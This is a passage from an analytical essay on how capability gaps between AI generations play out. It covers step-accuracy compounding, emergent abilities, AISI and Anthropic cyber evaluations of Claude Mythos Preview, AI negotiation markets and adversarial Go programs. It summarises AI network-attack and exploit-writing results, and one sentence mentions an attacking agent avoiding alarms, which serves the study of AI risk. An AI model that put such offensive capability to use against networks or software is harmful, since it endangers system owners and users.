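A weaker model is also a poor checker of long work. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that models had particular trouble locating the first error in long runs, and that smaller open models generally lost more accuracy on these runs than leading ones. Some answers, though, are much easier to check than to find, such as a password or a program that has to pass a set of tests.

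Even a weak model can finish much longer tasks by retrying, if it has a reliable way to check its work. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would need about 1,000 full attempts, on average, to complete a 690-step task once. If it can test and save its work every 69 steps, each section takes about two attempts, and the whole task takes about as many steps as two full runs.

Voting can replace the check when nobody knows the right answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, which takes over a million moves with 20 disks. The system repeatedly asks a model for the next move until one answer is k votes ahead. If there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance that the right one wins follows the gambler's ruin formula, where step accuracy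 is the chance of winning each round and each side starts with k units. The system solved the puzzle without an error, using relatively small models that did not reason before answering.

Voting can let a weaker model overtake a stronger one. Suppose each model answers every step repeatedly until one answer leads by a set number of votes. On a million-step task, a model with 99% accuracy per step that requires a four-vote lead finishes without error about 99% of the time, compared with 88% for a model with 99.5% accuracy that requires a three-vote lead. The weaker model uses about a third more calls per step. If both require a four-vote lead, both almost always finish. But the stronger model makes a sixteenth as many errors as the weaker one, so it could complete tasks sixteen times as long with the same success rate, and the gap between them is wider on a billion-step task.

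These calculations assume that votes are independent, that the right answer is the most likely one, and that someone has defined the steps in advance. Few real projects come with a million steps already separated and labelled. Meyerson and colleagues gave each call only the information needed for its own step. When Sinha and colleagues kept a Gemma3 model's whole record in view, voting helped it very little, probably because every vote was exposed to the same earlier mistakes. *LEAD* (2026) likewise found that isolating each step improved reliability more than just shortening the record.

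*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, concludes that success on long tasks increasingly depends on the harness and its recovery methods more than on the model's own reliability, although the two are hard to separate. A rival one generation behind can copy a harness much sooner than it can train a better model. However, the extra model calls still take money and time, and a contest against the clock may not leave enough time for them.

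### When compounding overstates a generation's gain

Treating a benchmark score as per-step accuracy can overstate the gain. A model that scores 99% may fail at random 1% of the time, or it may always fail the same 1% of problems and never the rest. In the second case, its errors don't compound as tasks get longer. It can finish a task of any length that avoids those problems, and it fails any task that includes one. A new generation that scores 99.5% fails half as many problems, but it can't necessarily finish tasks twice as long.

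METR's data suggest that real failures are partly of this kind. According to a count that Zhao cites, a model either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. METR also found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks, partly because of poor perception, so an agent that can program for hours may still fail a task because it can't find a button.

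A single hard step limits how much a model gains from better reliability on the other steps. If two models each get past that step 30% of the time, neither can finish the task more than 30% of the time, even if it completes every other step perfectly. An upgrade that improves only the routine steps will then look much more valuable in the formula than in practice.

The gain is also small when tasks are short or mistakes are easy to undo. On a five-step task, increasing the accuracy of each step from 99% to 99.5% raises the success rate from 95% to 97.5%. An office worker who reviews each draft would barely notice the difference. An agent attacking a computer network may have to complete dozens of steps without setting off an alarm, so the same upgrade could help it far more.

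## Do new abilities appear suddenly between generations?

A model that finishes a long task for the first time seems to have gained a new ability, even if it is only making fewer errors. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether such sudden gains are real or come from how people score the tests. The answer affects how much warning a rival gets. A rival that measures finely enough can see a gradual improvement coming, but an ability that arrives all at once could open a qualitative gap before the rival has reason to prepare.

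### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning, translation from a few examples and specialised coding tasks among the reported cases. Typically, models do no better than guessing until they reach a certain size, and then do far better. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

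Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how the models were scored. Researchers often gave credit only for a completely correct answer, and such a score can stay near zero for a long time while a model steadily improves. When the three replotted the results with scores that change gradually, such as the probability a model gives to the correct text, most of the curves became smooth, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025).

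Suppose six models of increasing size do sums with ten-digit answers, and the larger models are more likely to get each digit right. If mistakes in different digits are independent, the chance of getting the whole answer right is the digit accuracy raised to the tenth power, as with step accuracy in long tasks.

| Model | Digits correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 50% | 0.1% |
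| 2 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 3% |
| 4 | 80% | 11% |
| 5 | 90% | 35% |
| 6 (largest) | 99% | 90% |

Digit accuracy rises by 9 or 10 points each time. But on a test of 50 sums, each of the two smallest models would most likely get none completely right, and a researcher might conclude that small models can't do such sums. The two largest models would then seem to have acquired the ability suddenly.

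A pass mark can produce an even sharper jump. In an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a model's underlying score grows smoothly with the logarithm of its size, but the benchmark records only whether the score is above a threshold. The recorded result goes from 0 to 1 at one size, although nothing sudden has happened inside the model. Most real benchmarks contain questions of varying difficulty, which makes the jump more gradual.

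### When only complete success counts

Schaeffer and his colleagues showed that steady improvement can look like a jump, but the jump may still matter. If the ten digits were the combination of a safe, getting only seven right would not open it. Model 6 would open the safe 90% of the time, and model 3 only 3% of the time.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability still counts as emergent if it appears suddenly on a pass-or-fail score but gradually on a finer one. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the mathematical form of the score can't settle this, because it also matters whether the model has mastered the task. In a contest, the finer score gives earlier warning, while the pass-or-fail score is closer to the outcome when only finished work counts.

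### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Some abilities appear abruptly even when measured on a gradual scale. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by their pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The researchers gave two sets of multiple-choice exams to copies of models saved at different points in training, and recorded the share of correct answers, the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities. All three improved sharply only once the loss fell below a certain level, so pass-or-fail scoring can't explain the jump.

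*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found sharp rises in the probability of the correct token, during training and from smaller models to larger ones. The paper traces these rises to attention heads, the components that pick out which earlier words a model uses to predict the next one. When the researchers patched a small set of these heads, models showed abilities before they would have acquired them naturally. This suggests that the models already had everything else those abilities required.

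The 2025 work on phase transitions is narrower because it concerns changes during the training of small models. Several measures that can change gradually, including word length and vocabulary, shifted abruptly at the same time, which is hard to explain by the choice of any one score.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) is more sceptical. Claims of emergence usually assume that the ability is new, that the model isn't relying on memorised text or shortcuts, and that simpler models lack the ability. The paper found that nobody had conclusively verified any of these assumptions. Still, the experiments make it hard to argue that scoring explains every jump, and Schaeffer and his colleagues had allowed that some could be real. But the experiments relied on multiple-choice exams, single tokens and small models, which are very different from the extended tasks that leading systems might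 compete on, so they don't show how often a new generation suddenly gains an important ability.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

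A month later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. It finished 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It also completed AISI's other simulated network, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. Part of the improvement therefore came without a new generation.

Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview could turn flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser into working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In a later version of the test, with 250 trials, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and 29 partial successes.

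The table adds results from Anthropic's other tests and from *Firefox 147*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's charts. In CyberGym, models try to reproduce 1,507 known software flaws, each from a description. In the research task, an outside tester counted how many insights from unpublished machine learning work each model could rediscover.

| Measure | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
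| AISI's 32-step attack, average steps completed | 16 | 22 |
| AISI's 32-step attack, attempts finished | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Firefox flaws, partial or full success | 15.2% | 84.0% |
| Firefox flaws, working exploits | 2 in several hundred | 181 of 250 |
| Firefox without two of the flaws, partial or full success | 7.6% | 85.2% |
| Firefox without two of the flaws, working exploits | about 0% | 4.4% |
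| CyberGym | 67% | 83% |
| Research insights rediscovered | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Mythos Preview produced working exploits in 72% of Firefox trials, compared with about 1% or less for Opus 4.6. When partial successes also count, Mythos Preview's rate is only five to six times that of Opus 4.6, but the gap is still 69 percentage points.

The gap also depends heavily on which flaws the test includes. Almost every successful run exploited the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed them, Mythos Preview still made some progress in 85% of trials but produced a working exploit in only 4.4%. An evaluator who had started with this version of the test would have reported that Mythos Preview could only occasionally write a working exploit for the flaws it included.

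AISI's pass-or-fail result is imprecise because it is based on only ten attempts. A model that succeeds 26% of the time still has about a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row, so Opus 4.6 may have been close to finishing. If every step were equally hard and the first failure ended the attempt, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish about 22% of the time, and one that averaged 22 steps about 46%. The averages alone don't show whether the steps were equally hard or Opus 4.6 repeatedly got stuck at the same difficult stage, in which case its real success rate could be close to zero.

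On shorter tasks, the two models were much closer. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* reports that Mythos Preview completed more than 85% of AISI's apprentice-level tasks, about as many as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The larger differences appeared on tasks that required a long sequence of actions.

Both tests were easier than a real attack. AISI's network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalise models for actions that would have set off an alarm. Anthropic's Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox, a layer of protection that limits the damage from such flaws. Anthropic described Opus 4.6's exploits as crude and expected that Firefox's other defences would have stopped them.

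### Was Mythos Preview ahead of the trend?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought the reaction to Mythos Preview was overblown. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), he used a graph by the writer Ramez Naam to argue that the model was "not actually far off trend" on the ECI, which covers a much broader range of tasks than hacking or programming.

The graph was an estimate. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI had not released an official ECI score for Mythos Preview. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Naam said he converted the model's score to the public scale using Claude Opus as a reference point.

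Anthropic's own version of the index, which includes many private benchmarks, gives a different result. Progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as before, depending on where the earlier period ends. Anthropic attached large error bars to the model's score because few of its benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model well. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* takes the jump seriously but notes that Anthropic may optimise more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate the result. It adds that Mythos Preview may have used more computing power than the trend predicts, in which case later progress could slow towards the earlier pace.

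Measures that cover only cybersecurity also give conflicting results. Epoch AI built a version of the ECI from cyber benchmarks and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. *How good is Mythos?* pooled several cyber evaluations as what it calls a sanity check, and its median estimate puts Mythos Preview within a month of the trend. Its strongest evidence is CyberGym, on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport likewise called Mythos Preview's improvement over Opus 4.6 on CyberGym "solid incremental progress".

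These readings probably differ because they are based on different tasks. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw, which Opus 4.6 could already do two-thirds of the time, leaving little room for a jump. The two models differed most in turning a flaw into a working exploit and in finishing a long attack, which Opus 4.6 almost never did.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that disclosures of serious software flaws spiked around the arrival of Mythos Preview, with about 1,500 from 21 notable organisations. The timing is also some evidence, from outside the tests, of a real change in what AI could find. But Anthropic had given selected organisations access so that they could look for flaws in their systems, and some of the spike may reflect the extra searching.

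### What smaller models found

Another objection is that much cheaper models could do some of the same work. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* presents tests by AISLE, a company that sells AI security and argues that the system around a model matters more than the model. AISLE has a commercial interest in that conclusion, as Anthropic has in the opposite one. AISLE gave small, cheap models the code containing two flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight found the first flaw, including a model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. Only one fully worked out the second, which was subtler.

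AISLE had already isolated the relevant code and explained how it worked, so the models didn't have to search a large program for the flaw. After a reader's challenge, the company reran the first test on both the faulty code and a repaired version, with six models examining each version three times. All six found the flaw every time, but only one correctly cleared the repaired code every time, and four reported a flaw in it in at least two of the three runs. A model that reports flaws in safe code will also report them in faulty code, so the perfect detection score is weaker evidence than it seems.

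AISLE also asked the models how an attacker might use the first flaw, and many gave plausible answers. It didn't have them build or run an exploit, and Fort says the tests do not show open models attacking a system from start to finish. AISLE's follow-up, *System Over Model*, claims that small models with a simple scanner found the first flaw without being told where to look. This answers part of the objection about help, but it still concerns finding flaws rather than exploiting them.

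AISLE's results therefore suggest that Mythos Preview's lead in finding flaws was smaller than Anthropic's examples implied, at least for the simpler ones. AISLE's results don't explain the difference between two working exploits and 181. AISI's 32-step test is better evidence of a jump than either company's results, because AISI doesn't sell models or security products.

### How a steady index can go with an abrupt change

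Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score had risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. At that rate, it would rise a little over two points in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Even if Marcus is right that Mythos Preview was close to this trend, results on particular tasks could still have changed abruptly between the two models.

An ability may appear suddenly because steady progress crossed a threshold. In the sums example, digit accuracy rises by about the same amount with each model, but most of the gain in fully correct answers comes with the last two. An index made from many tests rises more steadily, as digit accuracy does, because the tests have different thresholds and only a few are near the current models' limit at any time.

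Models may also learn separate skills abruptly but at different times, so that the total grows smoothly. The 2026 paper on attention describes this hypothesis, which its proponents call the quantization model. Suppose each of 1,000 skills has an independent 10% chance of arriving with the next generation. That generation will almost always bring between 80 and 120 new skills, so the total is easy to predict even though nobody could say in advance which skills would arrive.

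The results for Opus 4.6 fit the threshold explanation fairly well, because the model already seemed to be approaching success. It could complete half of the steps in AISI's test, had written two working exploits, and had made at least partial progress in 15% of the Firefox trials. But the Firefox gap was still very large even when partial credit was counted, so Mythos Preview may also have learned some skill that Opus 4.6 lacked. The published scores aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

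### Forecasting a threshold

If an ability grows gradually, the best way to forecast it is to track the gradual measure. In the sums example, the three smallest models got 0.1%, 0.6% and 3% of answers completely correct, which gave little reason to expect 35% two models later. But their digit accuracy rose from 50% to 60% to 70%, and extending that trend by two models gives 90%, which corresponds to 35% of answers completely correct.

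Small errors in such a forecast become large ones near the threshold. If a researcher predicts a digit accuracy of 95%, plus or minus three points, the share of fully correct answers could be anywhere from 43% to 82%. The forecast would show that the ability was coming, but not whether the next model would be reliable or fail more often than it succeeded.

Forecasts can go out of date quickly. AISI tracks models' 80% time horizon on cyber tasks, with a fixed limit on how much text the models can process. In November 2025, it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

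The difference between the November and February paces becomes large over several doublings. AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours would take about five doublings, or 39 months at the November pace and 23 months at the February pace. Yet within eight months of Sonnet 4.5's release, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had succeeded on every attempt at AISI's six longest tasks, each estimated at eight hours or more. AISI warns that its evidence can't be used to predict when AI will reach a particular capability threshold.

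Rare successes can give a warning, but only if someone makes enough attempts to see them. For example, Opus 4.6 produced two exploits in several hundred attempts, which Anthropic called concerning at the time. This result suggested that reliable exploit-writing was within reach, but not that a model announced the following month would succeed more than 70% of the time.

Evaluators can also anticipate what later models will be able to do by giving a current model more resources than most users would. On AISI's simulated networks, models kept making progress as the token limit rose to 100 million, and AISI expected further gains beyond that. If a model needs a very large number of tokens to finish a task, a later one may well need far fewer. These methods don't help much with a skill that appears abruptly, because a weaker model may show no partial progress however many attempts or tokens it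 gets. Patching attention heads might reveal such a skill early, but researchers would still need to know what to test for.

A threshold can also move while forecasters are trying to predict it. By the time Anthropic published its comparison, Mozilla had fixed every flaw in the Firefox test, so the exploits would no longer work on an updated browser. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair other flaws. AISI is now adding active defences to its simulated networks, because a forecast of when a model can take over an undefended network doesn't show when it could take over a defended one.

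## What happens when stronger and weaker AI systems compete directly?

Most tests of AI systems have no opponent. When researchers have matched a stronger system against a weaker one, the results have ranged from a few dollars' difference on a sale to a hundred wins in a row. Some programs that play Go badly have even beaten the best Go programs.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market in which AI agents of unequal ability bargained over real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let Claude agents buy and sell personal belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade and at what prices, and each agent had a $100 budget. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals over the office messaging system without consulting the employees.

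Four copies of the market ran at the same time. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. Participants didn't learn about this until the end. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Because the same people offered the same goods in every market, the researchers could compare how each person and item did with each model.

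| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a 7-point scale | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the Opus agents' advantages in deals closed and prices were statistically significant, but their higher chance of selling an item was not.

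The median price was $12 and the average about $20, so having the better model was worth roughly an eighth of the average price. The two price effects add up, so the estimated price of the same item rises by about $5 if the seller switches from Haiku to Opus and the buyer switches from Opus to Haiku. Some differences were much larger. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

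Anthropic also reports an average price of $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, compared with $18.63 between two Opus agents. The $5.55 difference is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model, probably because the two averages cover different items.

People with the weaker agent hardly noticed the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus agents' deals 4.05 and Haiku agents' deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results when they saw both side by side and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. A gap people can't see may last longer than an obvious one, because they have no reason to look for a better agent. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively didn't help significantly.

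The participants were volunteers bargaining with colleagues at one company, and Anthropic was testing its own models. The price estimates cover only completed deals, so they may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities. Nobody was trying to trick the agents, but Anthropic warns that agents in a commercial market could face attempts to extract their secrets or plant instructions in their messages, which might widen the gap. Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are also different sizes of model from the same generation, so the experiment doesn't measure what a new generation adds.

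### Other negotiation experiments

Independent research supports the finding that better models get better deals. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), AI buyers and sellers bargained over consumer goods. Among Qwen models, those with more parameters did better in both roles, whether they faced one another or DeepSeek-R1. But the seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's. When GPT-3.5 was selling, the best and worst buyers differed by only 2.6% on the paper's measure of price reductions. In Project Deal, the effects were nearly equal for buyers and sellers, so the value of a better model in each role probably depends on the market and the models.

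A stronger negotiator can also benefit its opponent by increasing the total gain the two sides share. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares AI agents in a supply chain with a mathematical model of ideal bargaining. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and realised 95.4% of the surplus, which is the combined gain available from a deal. However, they took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for ideal bargainers. After subtracting the cost of delay, they kept only 66.2% of the surplus, while ideal bargainers would keep 96.4%. More capable models realised more of the surplus and more reliably avoided contracts that would leave them worse off than no deal.

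Better information did not reliably help negotiating agents that lacked the skill to use it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some agents what the other side wanted. These agents described those preferences accurately in their reasoning but did not reliably get better terms. Agents made concessions that suited the other side without consistently getting something they valued in return, and the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. Requiring agents to state what they wanted in return for each concession made single turns look more strategic but didn't make the agreements more efficient.

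*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) tested whether agents take account of bargaining power. In some scenarios, one side had a good alternative to the deal and plenty of time, while in others it had neither. Most models ignored the difference. Sellers in a weak position still opened with very high prices, and models tended to concede more from a strong position than from a weak one. An agent that bargains this way wastes a good alternative, which would otherwise protect it against a more skilled opponent. The models tested included GPT-4o-mini and the GPT-4.1 series, so newer ones may do better.

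### Successive Go programs

Go has produced much more one-sided results. In 2017, DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, had won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero then beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest of the earlier programs, by 89 games to 11.

The second result corresponds to a lead of about 360 Elo points. The first has no finite Elo equivalent, but a program with a 600-point lead would win 100 games in a row only about 4% of the time, so the real lead was probably larger. Both results show that a large gap in Go can leave the weaker side with few or no wins, but they don't show what a small upgrade would do, because the improvements in playing strength were large.

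Go programs from other developers continued the pattern. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) notes that ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. KataGo then beat ELF OpenGo after training for the equivalent of 513 days on one graphics processor, and later versions of KataGo trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days.

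### How much is a chess piece worth?

In chess, the stronger player can start without a piece to make an unequal game fairer. These handicaps, called odds, give a rough measure of how much skill can make up for fewer resources. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) reports that before 2023, even the best chess programs couldn't consistently beat people rated above 2000 when giving odds. Versions of the open-source program Leela Chess Zero now beat grandmasters at odds in fast games.

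The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs these versions on his home computers and has published many of the results. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) covers three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast-chess players. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) adds a slower contest and a set of games against leading grandmasters. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a public challenge with a $300 prize, in which Leela started without its queen and its opponents started without a knight. Each player starts with about three minutes in blitz games, about one minute in bullet games, and 90 minutes in the classical games.

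| Leela's handicap | Speed | Opponent | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Blitz | Nakamura | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Blitz | Nakamura | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Blitz | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Queen for a knight | Blitz | Jeffery Xiong | Lost 14–20 |
| Queen | Bullet | Nakamura | Drawn |
| Rook | Classical | 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |

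Xiong, whose official blitz rating is over 2700, was the only player to win the prize. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the same time limit, and only one other player came close to an even score.

The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that, in classical games, Leela would be an even match for a player rated about 2400 when starting without a rook, and for one rated about 2600 when starting without a knight. The difference between a rook and a knight therefore offsets about 200 rating points. The knight estimate is especially uncertain because the Jerusalem event included only two games at those odds.

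Extra time also offset part of the skill gap. At rook odds, Leela's results matched those of a player rated 2909 in blitz but only 2321 in the classical games. The human players in Jerusalem had much more time than Leela, which kept playing at blitz speed in up to 12 games at once. An earlier post, *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, says that extra time helps the weaker player much more than the player giving odds. A player who starts with an extra rook already has a winning position and mostly needs time to avoid mistakes.

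Avoiding mistakes for a whole game is hard. Nobody won at rook odds in Jerusalem with less than 97% on the website's accuracy score, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. As with the long tasks discussed earlier, someone can play nearly every move well and still lose.

Leela's style makes such mistakes more likely. It keeps the position complicated and avoids exchanging pieces, because each exchange makes the missing piece matter more. In Kaufman's example, being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. The five people who won in Jerusalem simplified the game, which left Leela fewer chances to use its greater skill.

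Calculating further ahead doesn't always help the side giving odds. Joshi tested two ways of searching for moves at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Positions examined per move | Win rate with ordinary search | Win rate with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Ordinary search assumes that the opponent will find the best reply. The further ahead it looks, the more reliably it finds an answer to each trap, so it stops setting traps. Search-contempt instead quickly estimates how the opponent is likely to reply and keeps that estimate fixed as it looks further ahead, which lets it plan to exploit mistakes that a weaker opponent will probably make.

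Leela's odds networks also practise against programs that imitate people. Kaufman says in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that each network learned from 100,000 to about 500,000 such games. Much of Leela's success at odds therefore comes from skill against a particular kind of opponent, which an ordinary chess rating doesn't measure.

### Programs that beat the champion and lose to amateurs

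Wang and colleagues trained programs, called adversaries, only to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Each adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but had no access to the network's internal settings.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The trick worked only when KataGo did little or no search. The researchers blocked it by letting KataGo pass only when passing could no longer change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

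The researchers then trained another adversary against the corrected version of KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. The adversary won 97% of its games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, it lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

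KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture, so its estimates didn't indicate that the opponent could beat it.

The same adversary loses to human amateurs, so no single Elo rating can fit all its results. Its 97% win rate against KataGo would put it about 600 points above KataGo, but its losses put it below amateurs whom KataGo would easily beat.

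People can learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top KataGo bot without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Knowing one weakness let Pelrine overcome a shortage of both stones and general skill, whereas a program that overcomes a lack of material in odds chess does so because it is much stronger than its opponent.

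KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The adversary soon stopped winning against the new versions. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of its games against one of them when that version examined 4,096 positions per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. The first alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The second was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design.

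| Defence | Positions the defender examined per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, first new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, second new adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

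The 91% came from a different trick, in which KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones for no reason. The other adversaries in the table all used some form of the ring. A person would handle these variations equally easily, but the defended programs didn't reliably apply what they had learned from one to the next.

The defences still made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of its games after the nine rounds won only 4% when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move instead of 512. Tseng and colleagues also found that a defender can learn to beat a known attack with little computing power. Finding new attacks to train against took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender.

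A leader may therefore be more vulnerable than its rating suggests if rivals can practise against its system. Keeping the system private and updating it often would make that harder but not impossible. Without further training, the ring adversary won 6.1% of its games against another Go program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero with the trick, and others have used it against several more programs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so these results don't show how often leading systems in other fields have similar weaknesses.

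### Why one gap is worth a few dollars and another wins every game

The contests differ in how much luck they involve, what resources each side has, how the rules turn performance into a result, and whether the weaker side can refuse to continue.

| | Project Deal | Successive Go programs | Odds chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | Considerable, since deals depend on who wants what | Little | Little, apart from human slips |
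| Starting resources | Equal budgets, different goods | Equal | The weaker player has extra material |
| What counts | Every dollar | Only who wins | A win, draw or loss |
| Refusing to go on | No deal, and the owner keeps the item or the money | Loss | Sometimes a draw by repetition |

Part of the difference comes from what the rules reward. Suppose a Go program gains an average of a tenth of a point on its rival with each of its moves, and luck typically changes each move's gain by half a point. After 120 moves, it is 12 points ahead on average and wins about 99% of games. In a ten-move game, it would win about 74% of the time. If the players instead paid each other a dollar a point, the same skill would earn it an average of $12 per 120-move game. A long contest in which only the winner matters therefore has a high decisiveness parameter, the exponent in Tullock's formula.

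The other side's freedom to refuse a deal limits what a stronger negotiator can gain. If a seller won't accept less than $10 and a buyer won't pay more than $16, a better agent can shift the price by at most $6. Pushing for more ends the negotiation without a deal. A Go player has no such protection, because leaving the game counts as a loss. Odds chess falls in between, because Leela generally allows a draw by repetition while it is still far behind. Several weaker players in Jerusalem took one, but in the prize challenge, draws did little to help players finish ahead.

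Luck and errors can keep a contest close even when the rules reward only the winner. In drone racing, human pilots with much slower reactions still won 40% of their races against Swift, mostly because the drone crashed. In the adversarial Go results, the weaker player wins without extra resources or much luck. It steers the game into a kind of position that the stronger player handles badly, so the stronger player's skill in other positions hardly matters.

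These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the rules, because nobody has measured the gap between Opus and Haiku on the same scale as the gap between two versions of AlphaGo. The two Go programs may have been further apart in ability. A better test would have the same pair of models compete in several kinds of contest.

A small bargaining edge could also become decisive in a harsher market. Suppose a shop resells goods at a 5% profit margin, and its rival's better agent buys the same goods for less. If the shop has to pay 12% more than before for its supplies and can't raise its prices, it loses money on every sale. Project Deal's participants could refuse every deal, keep their old bikes and lose nothing, but a shop that refuses every deal has nothing to sell and also goes out of business.

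## What did the Gulf War show about a technological lead?

Nobody has seen a stronger AI system fight a weaker one in a war, so people who expect AI leads to decide wars have to argue from military history. Leopold Aschenbrenner's main example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. The coalition had much better sensors and weapons, and its losses were very low. Historians and military analysts disagree about how much technology contributed to that result.

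### Aschenbrenner's argument

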